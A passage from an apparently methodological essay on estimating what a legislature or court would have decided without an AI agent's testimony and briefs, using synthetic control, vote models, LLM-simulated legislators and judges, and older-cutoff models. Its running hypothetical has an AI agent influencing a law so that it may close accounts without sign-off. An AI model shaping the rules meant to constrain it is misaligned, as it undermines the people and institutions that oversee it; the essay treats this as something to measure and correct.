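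Contamination can also make an effect look larger. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) recounts that Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks reduced purchases in the city, but purchases in neighbouring areas rose, probably because people shopped across the border. Anyone who used those areas as donors would have overestimated the tax's effect. Similarly, if the chamber's exemption led to a scandal over closed accounts, other states might pass stricter laws than they otherwise would have. Comparing the influenced state with them would then overstate how much the testimony had loosened its law.

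### A record that is short or blank

California had 19 years of cigarette sales to match, but laws on automated account closures have no such history. If no state had such a law before 2025, every state would score 0 in every earlier year. Any set of weights would then match the past perfectly, so the match would give no basis for choosing among them.

*Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) says the standard method relies on two conditions. Exactly one set of weights must best fit the period before the influence, and those weights must remain right afterwards. A blank record violates the first condition. An election could violate the second if a new majority made the influenced state resemble different donors.

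The agent could match states on other things, such as older consumer protection laws, party control and the size of the banking industry. Gilens and colleagues included party control, union membership, the number of large firms and other characteristics. Abadie and colleagues show that a single earlier year can be enough if each year's outcome depends only on the previous year's outcome, measured characteristics and chance. But that condition excludes the lasting unmeasured differences between states that a long record is supposed to capture. The agent would need a reason to think that voters' distrust of banks, for example, had no effect beyond what its data already covered.

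### From a score to a statute

Even with an accurate synthetic score, the agent could not determine whether it may close this particular account. A score of 5.2 could correspond to a broad duty of sign-off with an exemption or to a narrower duty without one, and one of these laws could allow the closure while the other forbids it. Also, no legislature could enact the synthetic state's law, because it is an average of three statutes.

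The researcher would do better to choose an outcome that matches the decision. She can record a 1 if a state's law requires sign-off for routine closures and a 0 if it doesn't. If the first and third donors require it and the second has an exemption, the weighted average is 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. If the donors are a good match and uncontaminated, the agent can treat this as a rough probability of 70 per cent that the chamber's state would have required sign-off. The researcher could also record whether each state had passed the bill with the exemption, passed it without, or passed nothing. Because the weights add up to one, the three averages would too, which gives starting probabilities for A, B and C.

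These figures are much cruder than a legislator's promise or a party's vote count. With three donor states, one state's decision can change the estimate by up to 0.5, and yes-or-no outcomes rarely follow the linear model that synthetic control assumes. The comparison is also little help in predicting how a court would interpret the word "routine", unless courts in the donor states have interpreted the same wording.

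### Bounds

When the evidence can't support a single estimate, researchers can report the range of effects consistent with it. This lets them replace an assumption that is probably false with a weaker one that is easier to defend.

The choice of weights is one source of uncertainty. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) considers every set of weights that reproduces the past trends and treats each synthetic state as a possible answer. With a blank record, every set of weights qualifies. The synthetic score for the sign-off law could then be anywhere from the lowest donor's 4 to the highest donor's 6, which puts the gap between 1 and 3 points.

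Wei also deals with contamination, without assuming that researchers know which donors the influence reached. He first assumes that, for every possible mix of donors, the mismatch after the influence is at most L times the average yearly mismatch before it. This allows less error for mixes that tracked the affected state more closely. Researchers can't observe the right value of L, so they try several. To judge whether a value is reasonable, they can treat each earlier year as if it were the year of the influence and calculate how large L would have had to be.

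This rule also fails when the past record is blank. If every state scored 0 in the past, every mix fits the past perfectly, so the rule allows no mismatch. It would then attribute all of the differences between the donors' scores of 6, 4 and 5 to the AI, which is absurd. Wei describes a version that avoids this by setting a minimum allowance for error, but the researcher has to choose its size.

The rule on mismatch can't limit a shift common to all the states, so the researcher needs some outside knowledge about the spillovers. In the sign-off example, assume again that the mismatch is zero and that the AI never made a donor's law stricter:

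- If it lowered no donor by more than 1 point, its effect on the chamber's state was between 2.2 and 3.2 points.
- If it lowered the donors by at most half as much as the chamber's state, the effect was between 2.2 and 4.4.
- If nothing is known about its influence on the donors, the effect could be as large as 7, because the scale ends at 10.

Sometimes a range is enough. If every law that scores above 5 requires sign-off for routine closures, and the uninfluenced score is between 5.2 and 6.2 under the first assumption, the agent knows that it needs sign-off. But if the weights are uncertain as well, the score could be anywhere from 4 to 7, and the agent can't tell from that range whether it needs sign-off.

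Wei applied these bounds to the Legal Arizona Workers Act, which required employers to verify that their workers could legally be employed. The law may have sent migrants to the states that researchers would use as donors. An earlier study found that it reduced the target group's share of Arizona's population by 1.5 percentage points. Once Wei allowed for spillovers of unknown pattern and for sampling error, the data were consistent with that reduction, with no effect, and with an increase.

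### Forecasting from the state's own past

Celli and colleagues propose giving up the comparison when spillovers reach everyone. They show that comparing units can't identify any of the effects they define if nobody knows how exposed each unit is. Forecasting from each unit's own history can still identify the policy's average effect, at least in the short term. They apply this to Buenos Aires, where police began guarding certain buildings after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994. The guards may have driven car thieves to nearby streets or scared them away from those streets too, so it is hard to say which streets the policy left unaffected. Celli and colleagues therefore also forecast thefts from past patterns, which doesn't require identifying unaffected streets.

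Forecasting from a jurisdiction's own past doesn't require uninfluenced jurisdictions for comparison, but that past must be stable and predictable. Car thefts are common enough to show a pattern. A chamber may vote on automated account closures only once in a decade, so those votes can't support a forecast, though its members' votes on hundreds of other bills might.

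## Predicting what a legislature would have passed

Political scientists use legislators' votes on other bills to see who tends to agree with whom, and place each legislator on a scale, usually from left to right. Other researchers use a bill's wording, sponsor and committee to predict whether it will survive. Both methods forecast what a legislature will do. To estimate what the legislature would have passed without its influence, the agent also has to remove the effect of its own testimony and predict the vote again.

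### A scale built from past votes

A legislator's position on the scale is her *ideal point*. If her ideal point is x, the standard model gives the probability that she votes for a bill as

P(yes) = σ(a + bx), where σ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each bill has its own a and b. A high a means almost everyone votes yes, as on a bill congratulating a sports team. The value of b measures how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the scale. With a = 0 and b = 3, a member at 1 votes yes with probability 0.95, a member at 0 with probability 0.5, and a member at −1 with probability 0.05.

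Researchers estimate a and b from the votes on the bill itself, so they can fill in how an absent member would have voted but can't forecast a bill that has had no vote. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) avoids this problem by estimating a and b from the bill's text, using 4,447 bills and 1.8 million votes from 12 years of the US Congress. Its two best models correctly predicted 89 and 90 per cent of votes on bills not used to fit them. But 85 per cent of all the votes were yes, so guessing yes every time would have done nearly as well.

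On two bills from 2010, one of the models that used bill text did little or no better than a simple guess. It got 93.8 per cent of votes right on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law, while guessing yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican would have got 93.4 per cent. A NASA bill split both parties, and the model got only 72 per cent right, the same as guessing that every House member would vote yes. Gerrish and Blei attribute this failure to their single left-right scale, which can't represent a bill with mixed support in both parties.

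The sign-off exemption could be another such bill, if members from districts with many bank employees favour it regardless of party. A model that correctly predicts 90 per cent of members' votes would still get six wrong in a chamber of 60, and the exemption passed by two votes.

### Which bills survive

Most bills never reach a vote of the full chamber. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, collected 51,762 bills introduced in the US House between 1993 and 2011 and found only 13.2 per cent got out of committee. Nearly 90 per cent of bills that committees recommend win their floor vote, so committees do most of the selecting.

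The researchers fitted their models to earlier bills and tested them on 6,571 bills from the last Congress in the data. Predicting that every bill would die gave an error rate of 12.6 per cent. Information about sponsors and committees reduced the error to 11.8 per cent, and adding the words of the bills reduced it to 9.8 per cent. The full model had an error rate of 9.6 per cent, but it correctly identified only 314 of the 828 bills that survived.

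One version estimated how committee members would vote from their past votes on similar bills. Using only the chair's estimated vote worked about as well as using the whole committee's. That is another reason for the agent to ask both how members would have voted without the testimony and what the chair would have done.

Accuracy is even less informative when the predicted event is rarer. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) studied 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which about 4 per cent became law. A forecaster who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 96 per cent of the time without identifying any of the laws. Only 64 of the 15,366 bills introduced in the 118th Congress had become law by June 2024, according to the Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* (2024), so the same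 forecaster would have been 99.6 per cent accurate at that point.

Nay therefore scored the probabilities themselves. One of his measures, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a bill that became law and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Using the chamber's past success rate as the forecast for every bill scored 0.035. The full model scored 0.029 with the information available when a bill was introduced, and 0.021 with the latest version of its text and other data.

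That second improvement would mislead the agent. The texts of 87 per cent of the bills never changed, because those bills got no further, so a revised text is a sign that a bill is moving. An ordinary forecast can legitimately use that evidence. But the latest text of the sign-off bill contains the exemption, which the chamber added after the testimony, so a model given this text would be using the effect that the agent wants to remove. The agent should use the record from before its testimony, plus any later events that the testimony couldn't have affected.

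*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) is the most relevant study for a state chamber. It used over a million bills from all 50 states and the District of Columbia to predict which would reach the floor. On average 41 per cent did, but the figure was below 15 per cent in New Jersey and Massachusetts and 75 per cent in Colorado and Arkansas. Predictions were 73 per cent accurate using only titles and short descriptions, 76 per cent using only sponsors, and 86 per cent using everything known at introduction. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee votes, raised accuracy to 94 per cent, but using them causes the same problem as using the revised texts.

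| Study | Prediction | Simple guess | Result of the guess | Result of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrish and Blei | Each member's vote on a new bill | Everyone votes yes | 85% correct | 90% correct |
| Yano and colleagues | Whether a House bill survives committee | Every bill dies | 87.4% correct | 90.4% correct |
| Nay | Whether a bill in Congress becomes law | The chamber's past success rate | Brier score 0.035 | Brier score 0.029 at introduction |
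| Eidelman and colleagues | Whether a state bill reaches the floor | The state's more common outcome | 68% correct | 86% correct at introduction |

Eidelman and colleagues fitted a separate model to each chamber and found that the useful predictors differed by state. Of the facts about a bill's sponsors, whether they belonged to the majority party was the most important in Wisconsin but among the least important in Texas. A general model of American legislatures could therefore be quite wrong about the chamber that considered the sign-off bill. That bill had also already reached the floor, and these forecasts of a bill's survival are little help in analyzing a floor vote of 31 to 29.

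### Simulated legislators

More recently, researchers have asked language models to play individual legislators. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, did this for 710 members and 47 important votes in 2024. They gave the model a member's name, party, country and a few other details, along with speeches from the debate with the speakers' names and parties removed. They then asked it to vote for, vote against or abstain.

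Because 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour, the researchers used a weighted F1 score, which combines how well a model identifies each kind of vote and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always voting in favour. The model almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a simulated member faces no consequences for defying her party, so she never needs to abstain to avoid voting against it. They also report that an earlier simulation of the US Congress, *Political Actor Agent* (2024), outperformed older methods of predicting votes.

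One of their experiments resembles what the agent needs to do. They had a language model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, then ran the votes again. Without any role to play, the larger Llama model had supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and with the reversed speeches it supported 32. Neither Qwen model changed any of its votes. So a simulated legislator's response to an argument depends on which model is used, and no real votes exist to show which model is right.

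When the larger Llama model did play members, the far-left and far-right ones turned against proposals much more often after the reversed speeches, while the centrists hardly changed. Kreutner and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble staying in roles whose politics differ from its defaults. An agent that relied on this simulation could conclude that its testimony had persuaded the members at the extremes when the model had only slipped out of their roles. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may stay in role better. A developer could check by simulating one of the field experiments on legislators, such as the Michigan phone calls, and comparing the simulated effect with the measured one.

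Simulation results also change with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, according to a review of earlier work in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). The model may also already have access to the outcome. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on forecasting whether AI-related bills will pass, uses a version that shows only the title because the summaries of most American bills gave away the outcome. Similarly, a language model exposed to news reports about the sign-off bill might repeat the 31 to 29 vote instead of estimating what would have happened without the testimony.

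*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates lawmakers by taking each one's recorded vote as given and generating reasons for it, because the designers don't want to replace the representatives' own judgment. This kind of simulation can't show how a lawmaker would have voted in other circumstances. But the agent could keep the recorded votes of members whom the testimony never reached, and simulate only the rest.

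### Removing the testimony and counting again

A model that forecasts legislation well can't necessarily be used to measure the effect of testimony. Suppose businesses mostly testify when a bill threatens them and is likely to pass. A model fitted to past bills could then associate business testimony with stricter laws, and it would predict a laxer law if the testimony were deleted from its inputs. The size of the effect has to be estimated from other evidence, preferably experiments such as those on lobbying. The voting model can then be used to identify which members' votes an effect of that size might have changed.

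Suppose the exemption has b = 3, and that the testimony raised a from 0 to 0.22. For a member at 0 on the scale, the probability of voting yes rises from 0.500 to 0.555. That is 5.5 points, close to what the legislative staffer achieved in the lobbying experiments. If she voted yes, and the testimony put nobody off, the probability that she would otherwise have voted no is

1 − 0.500/0.555 ≈ 0.10.

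For a committed supporter at 2, the same calculation gives about 0.0005, which is small enough to ignore.

Now suppose that four of the 31 supporters are at 0 and the other 27 are committed. Removing the testimony wins back none of the 29 opponents, so the exemption survives only if all four doubtful supporters still vote yes. A single change makes the vote 30 to 30, and a tied motion fails. If the four decide independently, the exemption fails with probability

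1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

The same influence matters much less when the margin is wider. With a vote of 35 to 25, switching all four votes to the other side would still leave a majority of 31 to 29, so the testimony could not have changed the result.

| Actual vote | Changes needed to defeat the exemption | Probability if the four decide independently | Probability if the four always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
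| 31–29 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 32–28 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 33–27 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 34–26 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 35–25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers the case in which all four follow the same colleague. The testimony is then less likely to have decided the closest vote but far more likely to have decided a vote of 34 to 26, so the agent needs to know which legislators follow which colleagues. It also needs a good estimate of each doubtful supporter's probability of voting no, here assumed to be 0.1. If it were 0.05, the exemption would fail with probability 0.19, and if it were 0.2, with probability 0.59.

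With the original 0.1, candidate law A, the bill with the exemption, has a probability of about 0.66. If the exemption had failed, the chamber would have decided on the bill without it. If that bill had an even chance of passing, B (the bill without the exemption) and C (no bill) would each get half of the remaining 0.34, or about 0.17.

That even chance is harder to justify than the first step, because the chamber never voted on the strict bill. The 29 opponents of the exemption would have been two votes short of passing that bill on their own. Some of them may have wanted a strict law, while others may have hoped the whole bill would fail without the exemption. Their votes on earlier consumer protection bills could help tell these groups apart.

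If the court would have had an even chance of reading the exemption broadly without the agent's brief, the formula gives a probability of 0.17 + 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.50, that the uninfluenced law permits the closure. The result would be 0.50 whatever the agent believed about the four votes, because the chance of permission is one half whether or not the exemption passes. Predicting those votes better would be a waste of effort until the agent knows more about either the strict bill's prospects or the court.

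### What a vote forecast leaves out

Even a correct forecast that a bill will pass may be a poor guide to what the resulting law contains. Nay gives the example of a short bill on housing taxes for service members, which had become the 906-page Affordable Care Act by the time it passed. A bill can also fail while its contents become law in another bill. Of the House bills that reached the Senate in the 2021–2022 Congress, 28 per cent became law on their own and another 12 per cent became law as part of other bills, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024). So even under C, the agent would have to check whether the sign-off duty might have passed as part of a larger bill.

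Small changes to a bill's wording can matter more than whether it passes. *Legislation and perception changes in congressional bills*, which draws on a year of work on Capitol Hill, argues against measuring legislative success by whole bills, because offices often fight over minute details. In the sign-off bill, the important detail is the word "routine", and none of the voting or survival models predicts how the chamber would have defined it. Simulated bargaining may eventually help predict such details. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) has language models negotiate as Flemish political parties after the 2019 election, and compares the result with the agreement the real parties adopted. However, a model may have read that agreement in training, so a match would be weak evidence that it could predict an agreement that was never written.

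The vote calculation also assumes that no one else would have acted differently. If the exemption's sponsor had counted only 30 votes, she might have won another vote by limiting the exemption to accounts with no recent activity. That narrower exemption is a fourth possible law, and it might not cover the closure. She might also have had votes in reserve, because party leaders with a secure majority can let a nervous member vote no. A result of 31 to 29 may therefore understate her support. In both cases, 0.34 overstates the chance that the chamber would have passed no exemption at all.

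Some decisions never produce a vote to learn from. CalMatters (2024) counted 668 California bills that died because a committee chair never gave them a hearing, and another 364 that their authors withdrew. Those bills left a text to study, but a member who drops an idea after a private conversation leaves no bill, so a model fitted to introduced bills can't be used to infer why she dropped it. If the agent's testimony discouraged someone from proposing a stricter definition of "routine", the agent's log of whom it spoke to may be the only clue.

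The records will also become less useful as AI takes a larger part in lawmaking. If agents have been drafting bills and lobbying members for several years, a model fitted to those years will predict how the chamber behaves under AI influence. Using only older votes avoids this but leaves out recently elected members. Language models trained only on older text have a similar drawback, since that text doesn't cover recent politics. If the four doubtful supporters are all in their first term, the agent has to choose between votes that AI may have influenced and no votes at all.

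## Predicting what a court would have decided

The last calculation used a guess that the court had an even chance of reading the exemption broadly without the agent's brief, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If the chamber's probabilities stay at 0.66 for A and 0.17 for C, lowering the chance of a broad reading to 0.3 gives a probability of 0.37 that the uninfluenced law permits the closure, while raising it to 0.7 gives 0.63.

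Researchers have been predicting judgments for decades, but nearly all of the evidence is about predicting who wins. It is harder to predict the court's reasoning, which later courts may follow as precedent. The agent's task is different from both because it has to work out how a case would have gone if one brief had been different.

### Who wins

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared how well a statistical model and 83 legal experts predicted decisions from the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. The predictions were made before the Court heard each case. The model used six facts about each case, such as the area of law, the type of party on each side and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It did not use precedents or the wording of statutes. The experts could read anything they liked, and 38 had clerked for a justice. A companion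 article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), also discusses the comparison.

The model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, and the experts 59 per cent. They were about equally good at predicting individual justices' votes, but the experts did worst on Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The experts did better than the model on narrow procedural questions. In one case about whether a statute stopped defendants from moving a lawsuit to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision upholding the lower court, while the model predicted a 5 to 4 reversal. The dispute over the word "routine" also depends on the wording of a statute, so a model that ignores wording could miss what matters to the decision.

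The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to pick those it suspects a lower court got wrong. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports that the Court reversed in 63 per cent of cases over 35 recent terms. Someone who always predicted reversal would therefore usually have beaten the experts' accuracy of 59 per cent.

Katz and colleagues built a model that covers two centuries of U.S. Supreme Court decisions and uses only earlier terms to predict each new one. They compared it with a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. The model did slightly better overall, but its performance relative to simple rules declined after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

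*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports the best recent result. Stiglitz trained a language model on briefs, lower court rulings and oral argument transcripts from 2010 onwards, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. He also reran the older models on that term.

| Forecaster | Cases | Outcomes predicted correctly | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 2002 term | 75% | About 63%, from the long-run reversal rate |
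| Ruger and colleagues' experts | 2002 term | 59% | About 63%, from the long-run reversal rate |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model, rerun | 2024 term | 72% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, rerun | 2024 term | 73–75% | 73% |
| People on a public forecasting site | 2024 term | 76% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 82% | 73% |

The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so Stiglitz's model beat always guessing reversal by about five cases. The model was also poor at predicting when the Court would not reverse, and correctly predicted only one of the six unanimous decisions to uphold the lower court.

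The model's probabilities are more useful to the agent than its accuracy. Its Brier score for individual votes was 0.17. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65 per cent chance of being for reversal, the actual rate, would have scored about 0.23. Whenever the model was at least 75 per cent confident about the outcome of a case, it was right.

General-purpose language models can also make these forecasts without special training. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four models were released before the term began, so their original training could not have included the rulings. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstate the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual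 justices' votes came from the tendency of certain justices to vote together.

These studies concern nine judges with long public records, but the sign-off case probably came before a trial judge who had never interpreted the statute. It may also be a hard kind of case to predict. Stiglitz's model did worst on cases decided by 7 to 2, getting only six in ten right. He suggests that lopsided votes can be hard to forecast because some involve technical questions on which the justices start with weak views and can be persuaded. If so, forecasts are least reliable in the cases where a good brief is most likely to change the outcome.

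### Facts written after the decision

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated people's rights. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a model could predict its rulings with 79 per cent accuracy, on cases where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model's input came from the published judgments, including the court's summary of the facts.

Critics objected that the court writes this summary when it already knows how it will rule. Judges who are about to find that a prison was inhumane have a reason to describe the cells in detail. A model can then pick up signs of the result from the description instead of forecasting it. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues found in 2020 that their models were right about 75 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 to 68 per cent of the time when they used past cases to predict later ones.

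*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests language models on 30 cases from this court, all published since April 2025. Using recent cases makes it less likely that a model was trained on the rulings, but the critics' objection still applies if the facts come from the judgment.

The agent could easily make the same mistake, because the judge may have taken the ruling's description of the closures from the agent's brief. As with the amended bill, the agent should go back to what existed before its involvement, in this case the evidence and the customer's complaint.

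### What the court would have said

The firm could win even if the closure was illegal. Suppose the firm would have won 70 out of 100 such cases with its human lawyers' brief, 30 of them because the customer sued too late. Only the other 40 would have produced a broad reading of "routine". An agent that used the forecast of a win would put the chance of a broad reading at 0.7 instead of 0.4.

Predicting reasons is harder partly because there is no agreed way to score the predictions. In the 2002 contest, the experts could answer only "affirm" or "reverse", so they had no way to predict that the Court would agree with one side on a narrow point. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers and policymakers care at least as much about the legal rule a case produces as about who wins. They think a statistical model could predict the rule if researchers had a reliable way to classify the legal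 arguments in past cases, but developing one is difficult. (When a federal court makes an Erie guess, it is also predicting a rule.)

Language models can write out a full predicted judgment, which removes the need for fixed categories, but someone still has to decide whether the prediction matches the real judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, human annotators and other models rate the quality of a model's reasoning. A high rating doesn't establish that the court would have used the same reasoning.

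Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds. A forecaster that expects the justices to disagree over principle will often fail to predict a procedural ruling.

Published opinions are also an imperfect record of how judges reach decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research showing that opinions often intentionally omit parts of the judges' reasoning. A judge might be persuaded by the agent's account of what sign-off would cost but justify the ruling with a dictionary definition of "routine", in which case the opinion would not show that the brief had influenced the decision.

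### Swapping one brief

As with testimony to a legislature, deleting a document from a forecasting model's inputs does not show how the document affected the decision. Stiglitz trained one version of his model with transcripts of oral argument and another without them. The transcripts made predictions much better for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A justice's questions reveal what she already thinks, so a transcript can improve a forecast even if the argument changed nobody's mind. The difference between the justices therefore does not show that good advocacy persuades Jackson and not Alito. A brief can also improve a forecast without persuading anyone, since it is easier to write a strong brief for a strong case.

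A better test gives a language model all the papers in the case, asks how the court would rule, and then changes only the firm's brief:

1. Choose a model whose training ended before the agent filed its brief, and switch off its access to the internet.
2. Give it the statute, the evidence and both sides' briefs, and ask many times whether the court would read "routine" broadly.
3. Replace the agent's brief with one that the firm's human lawyers write without seeing it, and ask again.
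4. Compare how often the model predicts a broad reading.

If the customer's lawyers answered the agent's arguments in a later filing, that filing would also have to be rewritten. Otherwise the simulated court would receive replies to arguments nobody had made.

Suppose the model predicts a broad reading in 62 per cent of runs with the agent's brief and in 48 per cent with the human one. Some of the 14-point gap may come from differences in wording that would not affect a judge. The researcher can check this with a version of the placebo tests used with synthetic control, replacing the human brief with others that make the same arguments in different words. If these replacements often change the result by 10 points, a 14-point gap is weak evidence that the agent's brief made a difference.

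The researcher can also remove one argument at a time. If the whole gap disappears when she deletes a single precedent, she only has to judge whether the human lawyers would have found that precedent themselves, which is much easier than judging how persuasive an entire brief is.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how easily models acting as judges can be persuaded. The model's instructions are to say how a US, English or Irish court "should decide" the case. Counterfactual binding requires predicting how the court *would* decide, because a model can rate one side's argument as better and still predict that the court will disagree.

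### Language models as judges

Even a well-run test of this kind measures the brief's effect on the model, not on the court. The result is evidence about the court only if the model and the judge respond to the same things, and the best-known comparison found that they don't.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by changing its instructions, with little success.

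If the same is true of the sign-off case, the simulation would exaggerate the effect of an agent's brief that added three helpful precedents, but miss the effect of one that portrayed the firm as a small lender struggling with fraud.

Kolt cites Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) as a counterweight to this work. Choi found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation depend heavily on how researchers word the question, how they extract an answer from the output, and which model they use. His results make the model look erratic, unlike the strict but steady judge that Posner and Saran's results suggest.

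Both findings can be right, because a model may follow precedent consistently when the question stays the same and still change its answer when the question is reworded. For the agent, sensitivity to wording and insensitivity to sympathy are different kinds of error. It can reduce the first by averaging the model's answers over many wordings, but averaging won't correct the second. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate judges better, though researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

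Using several models helps less than one might expect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided since 2006, and found that their positions were closer together than those of the justices. Agreement among five models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five judges. Having the model that wrote the brief also play the judge would be especially unwise, because it may favour the arguments it would have chosen.

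Researchers could test directly how judges respond to the agent's brief by giving it to half of a group of retired judges and the human brief to the other half, with everything else the same. But a group of 31 is too small. If about half the judges favoured a broad reading, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 35 percentage points. The experiment could easily miss an effect the size of the one in the first section's hypothetical, where the brief raised the firm's chances from 40 to 60 per cent. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 200 judges in each half.

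No firm could do that for every lawsuit. A developer might do it for a few typical cases and check the simulation against them, as with the field experiments on legislators. If the simulated effects were consistently too large or too small, the agent could correct for the difference.

### Models trained only on older text

A language model trained today may reflect the agent's influence if its training text includes the ruling or articles about it. One remedy is to use a model whose training text stops at an earlier date. In 2024, Felix Drinkall and colleagues introduced Time Machine GPT, a series of such models with successive cut-off dates. Songrun He and colleagues built the ChronoGPT models in 2025 for research on financial markets, where a model trained on later news makes a trading strategy look better than it is. Researchers in Zurich have trained the Ranke-4B family of models on historical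 text, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

These models are small compared with leading commercial ones, partly because much less text survives from before a given date, so they are likely to be worse at legal reasoning. Text from after the cut-off can also get into the training data. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, and a web page may keep its old date after someone updates it. Some later knowledge can also get in if the developers use examples written by a newer model to teach the model to answer questions.

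A more basic difficulty is that law without the agent's influence differs from law before the agent existed. Even without the agent's brief, the judge would have lived through the years since the model's cut-off and would know about recent bank frauds, new consumer protection statutes and other courts' rulings on automated decisions. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no information about computers, let alone automated systems that close accounts. At best, it could suggest how a judge in 1913 would have reacted to the idea.

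A model with an earlier cut-off can't know the sign-off statute, but the prompt can include it along with other missing material. This is simple for candidate law A, since its text is the enacted one. Recent precedents are harder. If the agent leaves them out, the simulated judge will be working with outdated law. But including them may bring back the agent's own influence, because some of those rulings may rest on briefs it wrote in earlier cases.

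This is easier because influence is defined narrowly. The agent needs a model that predates its own testimony and briefs on this subject, not one from before AI, so an ordinary commercial model from the previous year may be enough. The model's developer would have to keep it available, and the agent would have to give it the later statutes and rulings that the agent's own filings could not have affected.

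## How precedent carries an early influence forward

An agent simulating a court has to leave out any rulings its own filings could have affected, and that gets harder with every judgment. The court's broad reading of "routine" is now a precedent. Other judges may follow it, firms and customers will consider it when deciding which disputes to fight, and the legislature may accept it or rewrite the statute. All of them might have acted differently without the agent's brief.

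### Path dependence in case law

A process is *path dependent* if its later states depend on the order and content of earlier ones. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) traces the concept to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw distinguishes path dependence from chaos. A chaotic system never settles down, but a path-dependent one settles into one of a few stable states, and early events determine which.

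*Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway 2001) applies the idea to the common law, which courts build up case by case. Under *stare decisis*, lower courts must follow higher courts' earlier decisions, and courts give significant weight to their own. Hathaway finds that each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form, which economists call increasing returns. Courts also develop new law from existing law, so a court that dislikes the broad reading of "routine" will probably narrow the existing test instead of writing a new one. The order of cases matters too. If the first dispute concerns an account that nobody has used for years, the judge may adopt a broad test that she would have rejected if a harder case had come first.

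A precedent can also affect questions that the court never considered. Capps (2026) argues in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that a judge who respects a precedent must assume that the proposition it stands for is true and adjust her other beliefs to fit. A judge who accepts that software can close an arguably routine account on its own may find it easier to accept automated refusals of insurance claims, under a statute the agent had nothing to do with. Extending the first ruling in this way makes it harder to undo. Bell writes in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends on how many other parts of the law rest on a rule.

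There is good evidence that judges follow precedent, but it doesn't show that precedent constrains them more as it accumulates. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* uses the random assignment of cases in US federal courts, so the differences it finds between judges don't merely reflect differences between their cases. It finds that judges are motivated to follow the law as well as by their policy preferences. Lindquist and Cross (2005) tested the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that judges are like novelists who each add a chapter to the same book, and so have less freedom as the book grows. They found that as precedents accumulated further, precedent mattered less and judges' ideology mattered more. One possible reason is that a large body of cases contains precedents that support each side.

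In a 2008 citation study, James Fowler and Sangick Jeon mapped the citations in 30,288 US Supreme Court opinions. They found that cases the Court later overruled had tended to be much more important in the network than other cases, and that their importance then declined, so even a central precedent can be overruled. Chang and Miller (2024) examine "precedential decay" by looking at when judges cite older cases and at how soon and how often later judges cite new ones. But citations measure how much judges use a case, not how far it moved the law, and a rule can be so settled that nobody cites it.

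### Precedential cascades

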